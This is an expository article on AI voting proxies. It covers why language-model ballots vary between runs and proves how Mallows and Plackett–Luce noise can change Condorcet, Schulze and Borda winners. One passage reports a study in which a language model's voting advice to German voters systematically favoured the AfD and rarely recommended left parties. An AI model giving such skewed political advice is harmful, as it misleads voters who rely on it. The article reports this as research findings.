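# Random inconsistency in AI voting proxies and its effect on Condorcet, Schulze and Borda voting

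## AI voting proxies, random error and the three counting rules

An AI voting proxy is a model that produces a ballot on behalf of a particular person. The person supplies some evidence of what they want, the model uses it to rank the options, and a counting rule combines that ranking with everyone else's. Many recent proxies use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can return different rankings when given the same request twice.

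A run is one sampled answer to a prompt. Random error, or sampling noise, is the part of a proxy's error that changes from run to run. How much it can change an election depends partly on the counting rule. Condorcet and Schulze counting compare options two at a time and look for majorities, while Borda counting adds up points. A few altered ballots can reverse a narrow majority while barely changing the points totals. They can also change which option leads on points without reversing any majority.

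### What a proxy receives and returns

Some proxies learn from past choices. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes proxies for people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each compared roughly 100 pairs of organisations that might receive a donation, given the type of donation and seven facts about each organisation, such as its distance from the donor. A model fitted to each person's answers then predicted how that person would rank hundreds of possible recipients.

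A language model can start from prose instead. The prompt in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contained a written biography of a voter and a policy proposal, and the model returned "Yes" or "No" with a reason. The proxies in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) bid in auctions. Each proxy keeps a transcript of every question its person has answered and converts it into bids that attach a value to each bundle of goods.

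So the output may be a full ranking, a set of answers about pairs, or a set of scores. Scores need only sorting, though two scores that lie close together give an order that a small disturbance can reverse. Pairwise answers are more awkward. Ten options make 45 pairs, and nothing forces 45 separate answers to agree with one another. A model may put A over B, B over C and C over A; these are intransitive answers, and no ranking fits them. The operator can force them into a ranking or count the pairs as they stand, since all three rules need only the totals for each pair. (With two options, as in a yes/no vote, the rules all reduce to simple majority. They can differ only from three options upwards.)

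### Why two runs differ

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, give the formula that converts scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. In their worked example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the highest-scoring token has a probability of 0.637. This rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. If the four tokens were the names of four options, a proxy at temperature 1 would put its favourite first in about 64 runs out of 100.

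The chosen token joins the text on which the model bases its next choice, so one early difference can spread. A proxy that writes out its reasons before ranking may begin a sentence differently, arrive at a different argument and end with a different ballot. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an operator who fixes the generator's state, the model, the prompt and the numerical conditions will get the same answer again. Few users of a commercial service control all of these.

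At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token at every step (greedy decoding) and draws nothing at random. Its answers still vary because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. The forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: on a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. *LLM-42* (2026) explains why the order changes on a busy server. Servers process requests in batches, the same request may share its batch with different requests each time, and the graphics chip chooses its order of summation according to the size of the input. The developer Simon Willison (2025) relays the conclusion of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identical requests get different answers mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies.

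Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They ran the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and the leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). When they ran each text alone twice, it never changed. All 62 flips happened at near-ties, where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Coarser rounding produced more flips. In a comparison of number formats on one chip, they counted none with 32-bit numbers, 45 with the 16-bit format float16 and 320 with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format.

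Even a rate of 0.19% per step can add up, because an answer has many steps. Without the remedy that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, 53.8% of the answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed in at least one token between single and batched processing. A different token does not necessarily change a ranking, so experiments would have to measure separately how often rankings differ.

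Strictly speaking, this disturbance is deterministic, because the same batch shape on the same machine gives the same result every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore prefer to describe it as a small set of arithmetic paths. But the voter cannot see or choose the path, so in an election the disturbance works like chance. It also persists above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the numerical differences as shifts in the token probabilities, which may also affect sampled answers. Operators who run their own hardware can remove the disturbance with software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this is somewhat slower.

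The big providers are phasing out the zero temperature setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists temperature among the parameters removed in the October 2026 version of its API, which returns an error if a request includes it. Google's documentation for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the service ignores any custom temperature, and Google tells developers to remove the setting from their requests. Even where the setting was still available, Anthropic cautioned that results at temperature 0.0 would not be fully deterministic. A proxy on one of these services will therefore have some random error, which its operator has to plan for.

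### Random error and systematic error

Suppose Maria prefers A to B and B to C. Her operator sends the same prompt to her proxy 100 times, and it returns A>B>C in 80 runs and B>A>C in 20. The 20 wrong ballots are random error, and a majority vote among the runs would recover Maria's ranking. If a different model returns B>A>C in all 100 runs, it has no random error but does have systematic error, which recurs in every run. Many proxies will have both. If a model returns B>A>C in 70 runs and A>B>C in 30, the majority is wrong, and more runs would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

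*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) provides a real case of systematic error. It compared a language model's advice to German voters with the recommendations of a benchmark, the Expert model. The language model was much more likely than the Expert model to recommend the right-wing AfD, and it rarely recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties on the left. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random errors would be spread across all the parties, including those two. Survey respondents may have concealed some AfD votes, which could explain a gap between the advice and the votes they reported, but not the gap between the two models.

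Wording is a third source of variation. A proxy may rank the options differently if the prompt describes them in other words or lists them in another order. Fixing the prompt stops this variation, but any bias the prompt introduces then becomes part of the systematic error. Shuffling the options before each run instead turns any bias from their order into random error. In practice, the two kinds of error are easy to confuse because the prompt includes more than the visible question. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* observes that people seldom open a new account before asking a chatbot for voting advice. Earlier conversations therefore influence the reply, and two requests that look identical can be different prompts.

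Random errors in rankings do not necessarily cancel out over many voters. Error can only move a top-ranked option down and a bottom-ranked option up, so it tends to pull options towards the middle. The pull differs between groups of voters if they rank the same option in different places.

### Condorcet, Schulze and Borda

All three rules can start from one table, which records how many voters rank X above Y for each pair of options X and Y. The pairwise margin of X over Y is this number minus the number who rank Y above X.

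A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons, so all its margins are positive. Majorities can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, even when every ballot is a consistent ranking. When such a majority cycle includes all the leading options, there is no Condorcet winner.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. With three options a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place nothing. An option's total is also the sum of its votes in all the pairwise comparisons. For n voters and m options this can be written with margins:

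Borda total of X = ½ × [n(m − 1) + sum of X's margins over the other options]

A large margin over one rival can thus make up for a defeat by another, which a Condorcet count never allows.

Election 1 shows the conflict. It has 100 voters, of whom 55 rank A>B>C and 45 rank B>C>A.

| Comparison | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| A over C | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| B over C | 100 | 0 | 100 |

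A beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count elects B. B gets 145 points, 55 from the first group and 90 from the second. A gets 110, all from the first group, and C gets 45. B leads because every voter ranks it above C, while 45 voters rank A last. Swapping A and B on just six of the first group's ballots would reverse A's win over B.

The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares the strongest chains of majorities between options. Debian, Wikimedia and many other organisations have used it. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines the method using these chains, which it calls paths, and the count takes four steps.

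1. For every ordered pair of options, take the margin as the strength of the direct link from one to the other.
2. List the paths from X to Y. A path may go directly or pass through other options, but may visit none of them twice. Its strength is that of its weakest link.
3. Let P[X,Y] be the strength of the strongest path from X to Y.
4. Place X above Y if P[X,Y] is larger than P[Y,X]. An option wins if no other option stands above it.

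Schulze proves that the relation in step 4 has no cycles, so at least one option always survives. Other measures of a link's strength exist, such as the number of votes on the winning side, but they give the same result when every voter ranks all the options. To avoid listing every path, a computer takes each option i in turn as a possible intermediate stop and, for every pair j and k, replaces P[j,k] with the smaller of P[j,i] and P[i,k] whenever that is larger. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of options, which is easily manageable for ballots of ordinary size.

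In Election 1 the procedure confirms A as the winner, because no chain of majorities leads to A. Of the 40 voters in Election 2, 17 rank A>B>C, 13 rank C>A>B and 10 rank B>C>A. A beats B by 30 to 10, B beats C by 27 to 13, and C beats A by 23 to 17, so the margins are 20, 14 and 6. These majorities form a cycle, so the procedure has to compare paths to find the winner.

| From and to | Direct margin | Strongest path | Strength |
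|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 | A→B | 20 |
| B to A | −20 | B→C→A | 6 |
| A to C | −6 | A→B→C | 14 |
| C to A | 6 | C→A | 6 |
| B to C | 14 | B→C | 14 |
| C to B | −14 | C→A→B | 6 |

When the strongest paths are compared, A ranks above B by 20 to 6 and above C by 14 to 6, so the Schulze method elects A, although a majority prefers C to A. The method in effect overrules C's defeat of A, the weakest of the three defeats. Picking the option whose worst defeat is smallest usually gives the same winner. Here that option is A, whose worst defeat is by 6, compared with 14 for C and 20 for B. Schulze cites simulations in which this simpler rule agreed with his own in almost 99% of cases.

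Borda also elects A in Election 2, with 47 points to 37 for B and 36 for C. The cycle depends on a margin of 6, so random error can easily break or redirect it.

### Two models of random error

Proofs and simulations need a precise account of how a ballot goes wrong, and two models do most of the work. The older of them, the Mallows model, starts from a true ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse. The number of reversed pairs is the Kendall tau distance, d. The probability of a ballot is

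Pr(ballot) = φ^d / Z

where φ lies between 0 and 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With φ near 0 the true ranking almost always comes out, and with φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

For three options, Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³. If φ = 0.5 and the true ranking is A>B>C, then Z = 2.625. The ballot B>A>C reverses one pair and has probability 0.5 / 2.625, or about 0.19. The true ranking has a probability of only about 0.38.

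Kahng and colleagues give an equivalent recipe that shows why the model suits proxies built from pairwise predictions. The recipe orders each pair correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ) and wrongly with probability φ/(1 + φ), starting again if the results don't form a ranking. Their own models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. To convert this accuracy into φ, they treat each tested pair as if it consisted of the top option and the one in position κ of the true ranking, which gives φ ≈ 0.28 when κ = 3. They rejected setting 1/(1 + φ) = 0.9, which gives φ ≈ 0.11, because it would make the proxy almost infallible on options 30 places apart. A single accuracy figure therefore leaves the amount of noise quite uncertain.

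The Plackett–Luce model builds a ballot from the top down. Each option has a utility u, a number for how much the voter values it, and the model draws options one after another with better-liked ones more likely to come early. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, write the probability that option j comes first as

Pr(j first) = exp(βu_j) / Σ_k exp(βu_k)

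and each later place follows the same formula with the remaining options. A higher β means less noise. For two options the model says that X lands above Y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_X − u_Y))), a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model.

If exp(βu) is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the probability of A>B>C is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.38, the same as in the Mallows example. The probabilities of the other five ballots do not all match those in that example.

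| Ballot | Pairs reversed | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Plackett–Luce, strengths 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A>C>B | 1 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| B>A>C | 1 | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B>C>A | 2 | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C>A>B | 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C>B>A | 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The differences are small here because the strengths are evenly spaced. They grow when a voter is nearly indifferent between two options but feels strongly about the rest. Under Plackett–Luce, the near-tie flips almost half the time while the clear preferences hold. Mallows noise depends only on positions in the ranking, so it cannot reproduce this pattern.

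Plackett–Luce also suits language models because its formula is the same as the one for sampling tokens, with β in place of 1/T. If a proxy named each option with a single token, wrote nothing else, and kept the scores of the remaining options unchanged while ranking, its sampled ballots would follow Plackett–Luce exactly. Real proxies break these conditions because each token they write changes the scores that follow, and many reason at length before they rank. Plackett–Luce is therefore only a reasonable first guess about how they behave.

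Both models usually assume that errors on different ballots are independent, and this assumption matters more than the choice between the models. Sampling noise in separate runs should come close to meeting it. Systematic error may not, since thousands of proxies can share one underlying model and err in the same direction. Kahng and colleagues model the prediction error of a fitted proxy, which may well return the same wrong ranking each time. As long as such errors are independent between voters, they affect a single count just as random error does, so the same mathematics applies, but asking the proxy again would not remove them.

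### How to judge the result

Kahng and colleagues judge a rule by whether the predicted ballots are likely to give the same result as the voters' true preferences. This is the natural test for a proxy meant to stand in for people. It takes the rule as given, so if Election 1 uses Condorcet counting and noisy ballots elect B, the noise has caused a failure.

Noise that changes the winner can still leave the voters better off overall. Suppose the 55 voters in Election 1 value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other 45 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Electing A yields a total welfare of 55, and electing B yields 94.5, so the noise increased total welfare. Alipour and Goyal evaluate a rule by its distortion, which is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare the rule produces, for whichever set of voters makes that ratio largest. A rule with a distortion of 2 guarantees at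 least half of the best possible welfare. Welfare is calculated from the voters' true utilities, and the noise affects only the ballots.

Resistance to manipulation concerns what someone could gain on purpose. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) separates a voter's true ranking from the ballot the voter submits, and uses the sincere ballot, which reports the true ranking, as its reference. To test whether the submitted ballot helped, one can count the votes once with the sincere ballot and once with the submitted one, keeping all other ballots fixed. The submitted ballot helped if it leads to a winner who is higher in the voter's true ranking. A random error can pass this test, but it isn't manipulation because nobody chose it. It becomes a choice when a person can run the proxy several times and submit the ranking that suits them best.

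## Proofs about when random error changes the winner

### Error that shrinks every margin equally

The simplest kind of random error does little harm in a large election. Suppose every pair of options on every ballot has the same chance ε of coming out in the wrong order, and ε is below 1/2. A voter who prefers X to Y adds 1 to the margin of X over Y when the proxy orders the pair correctly and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. On average this voter adds (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. A voter who prefers Y subtracts the same amount. If M is the true margin, then

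expected margin = (1 − 2ε) × M

All margins shrink by the same factor, so none changes sign. The Condorcet winner still wins every comparison, every path in the Schulze count loses the same proportion of its strength, and the Borda totals keep the same order because they depend on sums of margins.

Individual counts scatter around these averages. With ε = 0.1, A's expected support against B in Election 1 is 54 votes instead of 55, with a standard deviation of 3. B therefore wins the comparison in about 7% of counts and ties it in about 5%. With 10,000 voters in the same proportions, A expects 5,400 votes and the standard deviation is only 30. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, limits the chance of a wrong or tied majority to

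exp(−(1 − 2ε)² M² / 2n)

For the larger election this comes to e⁻³², less than one in a trillion.

So a lead is safe from this kind of error if it is large compared with √n. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) found the same scale for local differential privacy, in which each voter randomises their own ballot before sending it so that nobody can tell with confidence what it was. They measure a lead by the smallest number of voters who would have to change their rankings to change the result. In plurality voting, which counts only first places, a lead of about √n is necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. Finding a Condorcet winner among m options requires a lead of about m√n if each voter sends a single message. The extra factor of m falls to √m if the counter can question voters in several rounds. Much of the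 extra factor comes from the privacy requirement, so √n is the better guide for proxies.

Adding voters does not make the result more reliable if the electorate is evenly split. When n voters choose between two options as if by tossing coins, the true margin is only about √n, the same size as the noise. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) gives a limit for majority voting, which implies that if each vote has probability ε of being wrong, the chance that noise changes the winner is 1/2 − arcsin(1 − 2ε)/π. If 5% of votes are wrong, that chance is about 14%, whether there are a thousand voters or a million.

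A proxy that returns complete rankings can also be equally likely to flip every pair of options. If it returns the voter's true ranking with probability 1 − 2ε, and otherwise picks a ranking uniformly at random, it gets each pair wrong with probability ε. But few models are likely to fail this way, because a proxy that sometimes swaps a voter's top two options will rarely swap the first and last.

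### How Mallows noise elects the wrong option

Mallows noise has this uneven pattern. With φ = 0.25, two neighbouring options keep their order with probability 1/(1 + φ) = 0.8. Kahng and colleagues give a formula for options further apart: the top option stays above the one in position κ with probability

κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1))

For κ = 3 this is 0.914.

In Election 1, 55 voters rank A>B>C and 45 rank B>C>A. A's supporters place A just above B, so their proxies reverse the pair 20% of the time and A loses 11 votes. B's supporters place B first and A last, so their proxies reverse the pair only 8.6% of the time and A gains 3.9 votes. A's expected support against B drops from 55 to 47.9.

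| Comparison | True votes | Expected votes with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 47.9 to 52.1 |
| A against C | 55 to 45 | 59.3 to 40.7 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 80 to 20 |

B now beats both rivals, so it is the likely Condorcet winner and the likely Schulze winner. Nobody's proxy is biased towards B in the ordinary sense. Each one returns its voter's true ranking more often than any other ranking, and the errors are independent. The bias arises because one camp's preference between A and B is easier to garble than the other's. (The same mechanism works in A's favour against C, where A's lead grows from 10 votes to 18.6.)

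Adding voters in the same proportions makes the wrong result more likely. With 100 voters, B beats A in about 68% of noisy counts. With 1,000 voters, B wins in about 97%, and with 10,000, A's chance of winning is less than one in a billion.

B becomes the expected winner at a fairly low level of noise, once φ exceeds about 0.127, which means that proxies order neighbouring options correctly less than 89% of the time. This is close to the 90% accuracy that Kahng and colleagues measured in their own models. That measured accuracy is compatible with either winner, because it might correspond to a φ of 0.11 or 0.28. At 0.11, A narrowly keeps its majority with 50.4 expected votes, but at 0.28 it falls to 47.6.

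Borda counting elects B with or without the noise. The expected noisy totals are 132 for B, 107 for A and 61 for C. The noise reduces B's expected lead over A from 35 points to 25, but with 100 voters B still finishes ahead of A in about 99% of counts.

### A failure theorem for majority rules and a guarantee for Borda

Election 1 is a small case of the example Kahng and colleagues used to prove that majority rules can fail. Their theorem covers all pairwise-majority consistent rules, which must rank the options in the order given by the pairwise majorities whenever those majorities include no ties or cycles. These rules include the Schulze method, Copeland's method, ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule.

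Take any φ strictly between 0 and 1, any number of options from three upwards, and any small probability δ. The theorem states that, for every sufficiently large number of voters, there is a set of true ballots such that

- the true majorities form no cycle, and every margin is at least a fixed fraction of the electorate;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the noisy majorities also form no cycle but put some pair of options in the opposite order.

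The proof divides the voters into two camps that agree on the ranking of all options except one. The larger camp ranks that option first, directly above its closest rival, while the smaller camp ranks the rival first and that option last. The noise therefore has the same lopsided effect as in Election 1.

With φ = 0.25 and three options, the divisive option needs the true support of more than 58% of voters to remain the expected winner despite this noise. With more options, proxies almost never misreport the smaller camp's preference, and the required support rises towards (1 + φ)/2, or 62.5%.

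The same calculation also shows when a winner under majority rules is safe from random error. Each pair on a ballot flips with probability at most φ/(1 + φ), so an option with more than (1 + φ)/2 of the true votes against a rival keeps its majority in expectation, even if that rival's supporters have perfect proxies. A Condorcet winner that leads every rival by more than φn votes among n voters is therefore safe in a large election. At φ = 0.25, this threshold is 25 votes per 100 voters, and many real contests are closer than that.

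The failure theorem doesn't estimate how often such electorates occur. It shows only that a bad example exists for each noise level and each large enough number of voters. The example isn't very far-fetched, though, since a candidate whom half the voters love and the other half hate would fit it. The theorem also doesn't show that the noisy winner is a bad choice for the voters. It compares each rule's result on the noisy ballots with the same rule's result on the true ballots, and Borda passes this test in Election 1 partly because it doesn't elect A even on the true ballots.

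For Borda, Kahng and colleagues proved a guarantee based on the gap between average scores, where an option's average score is its Borda total divided by the number of voters. Let β be the measured accuracy on options κ places apart, with β above 1/2, and choose any η above 0. There is then a constant T, which depends only on β and η, such that for every s of at least T × κ log κ:

if X's average true score exceeds Y's by 2s or more, noisy Borda ranks X above Y with probability at least 1 − ηⁿ

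The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of voters n. The required gap grows only slightly faster than κ.

The proof starts from a single ballot. Under Mallows noise, the chance that an option moves s places or more in a given direction is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). For X's average score to fall by s, the proxies together have to move it down by ns places. The proof lists every way of dividing those places among the voters, multiplies the small probabilities and adds up the results. The total is still tiny if s is large enough. Noisy Borda can reverse X and Y only if X's average falls by at least s or Y's rises by at least s, so doubling the bound covers both cases. For a large electorate the final bound on the error is roughly

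2 × [2e(1 + s)φ^s / (1 − φ)]ⁿ

The bound is useful only if the number in square brackets is below 1. With φ = 0.25 and s = 3, which is a gap of six points, that number is about 0.45, and the bound is negligibly small for 100 voters. With s = 2 it is about 1.36, so the bound is useless. Six points is a modest gap when proxies rank hundreds of food charities. But with three options, average scores cannot differ by more than two points, so the theorem does not cover Election 1. Borda's safety in that election follows from the direct calculation.

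The guarantee also doesn't cover options with similar scores, proxies with different values of φ, or errors that recur across voters. Kahng and colleagues warn that their two theorems are "not directly comparable", since one measures a lead by Borda points and the other by majority margins. Still, a wide Borda gap protects the order of two options under Mallows noise whatever the rest of the ballots look like, while a wide majority margin does so only if it exceeds φn.

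Work by Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) suggests that a narrow margin is not a reliable sign of a wrong winner. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, they let an adversary choose the true ballots and then add independent noise to each one. With enough voters, the noisy result is unlikely to be a tie or close enough for a small group to change. In Election 1 with 10,000 voters, B would beat A by about 430 votes and look like a clear winner. For Mallows noise, they found that the number of voters needed for this grows moderately with the number of options under Borda, but can grow exponentially under maximin, which elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest and usually agrees with Schulze.

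They also showed that Borda can still disagree with majority rule when ballots are noisy. Both favour B in the noisy Election 1, but with some other starting ballots, Borda will very probably elect someone other than the Condorcet winner of the noisy ballots.

### The reach and limits of Borda's advantage

A separate line of proofs also favours Borda, under noise that treats all pairs equally. Heilman supposed that voters pick their rankings uniformly at random, and that with some probability a ballot is replaced by a fresh random one. No expected margin changes sign under this noise, but the electorate is evenly split, so chance alone changes many winners. He conjectured that Borda preserves the winner best among rules that meet three conditions:

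- each option is equally likely to win;
- no voter has much influence;
- an option that loses every head-to-head comparison never wins.

Without the last condition, the best rule would be plurality, which counts only first choices. The Schulze method meets all three conditions, so if the conjecture is true, Schulze is no more stable than Borda in a large electorate of this kind.

Heilman proved that his conjecture follows from an older one about plurality voting, "Plurality is Stablest". *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) proves the older conjecture for three candidates when the correlation between original and noisy votes is at most 2/5. Together, these results show that Borda is the most stable rule for three options when noise replaces at least 60% of the ballots. A proxy that guesses at random 60% of the time orders only 70% of pairs correctly, well below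 the 90% in the food-donation project. Heilman's conjecture remains unproved for lighter noise, and *On the Propeller Conjecture* (2026) lists the geometric problem behind it as still open for four or more options.

Heilman also considered rules that must elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and wrote that he had no guess about which is most stable. So no theorem shows that Schulze, or any rival, is the best choice for an operator who insists on majority rule.

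Borda is also biased under Mallows noise, but less so. With three options and the same φ for everyone, the noise lowers the expected score of a first-placed option, raises that of a last-placed option by the same amount, and leaves that of the middle option unchanged. All expected score differences are therefore multiplied by the same factor, 0.714 at φ = 0.25. With four or more options, the differences shrink unevenly. For four options at φ = 0.25, a first-placed option loses an average of 0.318 points per ballot and a second-placed option loses 0.086, while third-placed and last-placed options gain 0.086 and 0.318 respectively.

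This can reverse a near-tie. Suppose 51 voters rank A>B>C>D and 49 rank C>B>A>D.

| Option | True Borda total | Expected total with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 202 | 190.0 |
| B | 200 | 191.4 |
| C | 198 | 186.8 |
| D | 0 | 31.8 |

A leads narrowly because of its first places, and the noise reduces the value of first places most. B is second on every ballot, so it loses less. As in Election 1, adding voters makes the wrong winner more likely, but the effect is far weaker. B would win reliably only with well over ten thousand voters in these proportions, and with 100 voters chance affects the result much more than the bias does. The guarantee for Borda doesn't rule out this case, because the true averages of A and B differ by only 0.02 points.

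### Proxies of unequal reliability

So far we have assumed that every proxy is equally noisy. In practice some people will have less noisy proxies, because they have answered more questions or have views that are easier to predict. This changes little if these people are spread evenly across the camps, but if they are concentrated in one camp, that camp gains influence under all three rules.

Random error can change the winner even with two options if one side's proxies err more often than the other's. Suppose 52 voters prefer A and their proxies are right 80% of the time, while 48 prefer B and their proxies are right 95% of the time. On average, A gets 52 × 0.8 votes from its own supporters and 48 × 0.05 from B's, for a total of 44. B gets the other 56, so B wins on expected votes.

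On average, a proxy with accuracy a adds 2a − 1 votes to the margin of its voter's preferred option. Each vote in the first group therefore effectively counts as 0.6 of a vote and each in the second group as 0.9, even though the count treats every ballot alike and all the errors are random. Kahng, Lee and their co-authors assume a single φ for all voters, which rules out this problem.

An operator who knew each proxy's accuracy, a, could restore the expected margin by dividing each vote by 2a − 1. This would make the result more variable, and it would make votes formally unequal, which would be hard to explain to the public. The operator would also have to estimate the accuracies, and the estimates are likely to be least certain for the people the operator knows least about.

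### Majority cycles

In Election 2 (17 voters with A>B>C, 13 with C>A>B and 10 with B>C>A), the Schulze method elects A because C's win over A is the weakest majority in the cycle. Mallows noise with φ = 0.25 changes the expected margins as follows.

| Comparison | True margin | Expected margin with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 20 | 9.7 |
| B over C | 14 | 5.4 |
| C over A | 6 | −0.3 |

On average, the noise breaks the cycle and makes A the Condorcet winner. On these ballots, each majority in the cycle comes from voters who rank the two options next to each other, while the opposing voters rank them two places apart. The noise therefore changes the majority's votes more often than the minority's. With only 40 voters, C still beats A in about 39% of noisy counts, A beats C in about 44%, and the rest are ties.

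The Schulze method elects A whichever way that comparison goes, as long as the other two majorities remain larger. Its winner changes if a different majority becomes the smallest in the cycle. Suppose the proxies of five of the 17 A>B>C voters return A>C>B instead. The margin of B over C drops from 14 to 4, below C's margin of 6 over A. C's only defeat is now the weakest in the cycle, so the Schulze method elects C, even though no majority has reversed. Borda still elects A, with 47 points to 41 for C and 32 for B.

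Random error can also create cycles. This may happen by chance in a close election, or systematically when some voters' proxies are less reliable than others'. Suppose 52 voters rank A>B>C, 24 rank B>C>A and 24 rank C>A>B. A is the Condorcet winner, with 76 votes against B and 52 against C. If the first group's proxies order each pair correctly 80% of the time and the other voters' proxies do so 95% of the time, then on average A still beats B and B still beats C, both by 65.6 to 34.4, but C now beats A by 56 to 44. With these totals, a pure Condorcet count returns no winner. The Schulze method still elects A, because C's majority over A is the weakest of the three.

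How often cycles occur depends heavily on the number of options. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assigned random proportions to the six possible rankings of three options and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. If a very large number of voters instead choose their rankings uniformly at random, the classical result is a cycle in about 8.8% of cases. So with three options, even purely random rankings usually produce a Condorcet winner.

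With many options the picture changes. Liu and colleagues proved that, for three or more voters with uniformly random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options m grows. A cycle among minor options need not affect the winner, so they also studied the chance that a Condorcet winner exists. With n voters it falls roughly in proportion to

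m^(1 − n/⌈n/2⌉)

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. For three voters this is 1/√m, so four times as many options halve the chance. For large electorates the rate approaches 1/m. Sauermann had already settled the rate for uniform rankings and an odd number of voters in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022).

Liu and colleagues showed that the same rate also holds, up to logarithmic factors, when some options are better liked than others. In their model, rankings follow the Plackett–Luce formula, and the options' weights may differ as long as the ratios between them stay within fixed limits as the list grows. When the list is long enough, even an option that all voters are somewhat more likely to rank first will usually fail to be a Condorcet winner, because some rival will happen to beat it.

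These results assume a long list and a fixed number of voters, so they suit a committee of proxies ranking thousands of texts better than a public vote on five proposals. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) covers the opposite case, a fixed list and a growing electorate, and illustrates it with the Mallows model. In that case, if errors are independent and there are no expected ties, the probability that the votes produce the same Condorcet winner, or the same cycle at the top, as the expected margins approaches 1.

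*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* cites a paper whose title states that uniformly random rankings maximise the probability of majority cycles. This result is relevant to very noisy proxies, because their ballots approach uniform randomness as φ approaches 1. It does not make uniform randomness the worst case for every election, since it must exclude electorates like Election 2, where the voters' true preferences contain a cycle.

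### When every voter estimates the same ranking

Much of the older theory supports the opposite conclusion about majority rules. It assumes there is one true ranking, for instance of job applicants by ability, and that each ballot is a noisy estimate of it. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah) proves that under Mallows noise, every pairwise-majority consistent rule recovers the true ranking using a number of votes that grows only logarithmically with the number of options. No rule can do better by more than a constant factor.

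This is consistent with the failure theorem because, if everyone shares one true ranking, A and B are the same distance apart on every voter's true ballot. Every proxy then has the same chance of reversing them, and that chance is below 1/2, as in the harmless case at the start of this section. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with φ = 0.25, 47 ballots are enough to recover the true order of all 45 pairs among ten options with 99% probability, and 73 ballots are enough for all pairs among 100 options.

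These results depend on what it means to hold noise constant as the number of options grows. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) examines how often the truly best option becomes the Condorcet or Borda winner. The probability stays roughly constant if the noise parameter φ is fixed, but falls if φ is rescaled to keep the noise proportional to ballot length. A fixed φ moves options by a limited number of places, which matters less as the list grows. An operator who measures φ on ten options should therefore not assume that the same value will hold for a hundred.

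Majority rules can lose their guarantee when the noise takes other forms. *Modal Ranking*, by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, considers every noise model in which rankings closer to the truth are more likely, for any definition of distance. It proves that no pairwise-majority consistent rule recovers the truth from enough votes under all of these models. Within a very large family of rules, the only one that does is the modal ranking rule, which returns the most frequent ballot. But it needs a huge number of votes. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so in most elections hardly any ballot would appear twice.

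The older theory applies to repeated sampling because one true ranking describes many runs of a proxy for a single voter well, though it describes an electorate poorly. This difference matters most for methods that try to discard bad ballots. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, constructed an algorithm that approximately recovers the central ranking of a Mallows model even if an adversary replaces up to 10% of the ballots after seeing all the others. The error depends on the corrupted fraction and on φ, and does not grow with the number of options. With ten options and 5% corruption, the proof requires at least 40,000 ballots before logarithmic factors.

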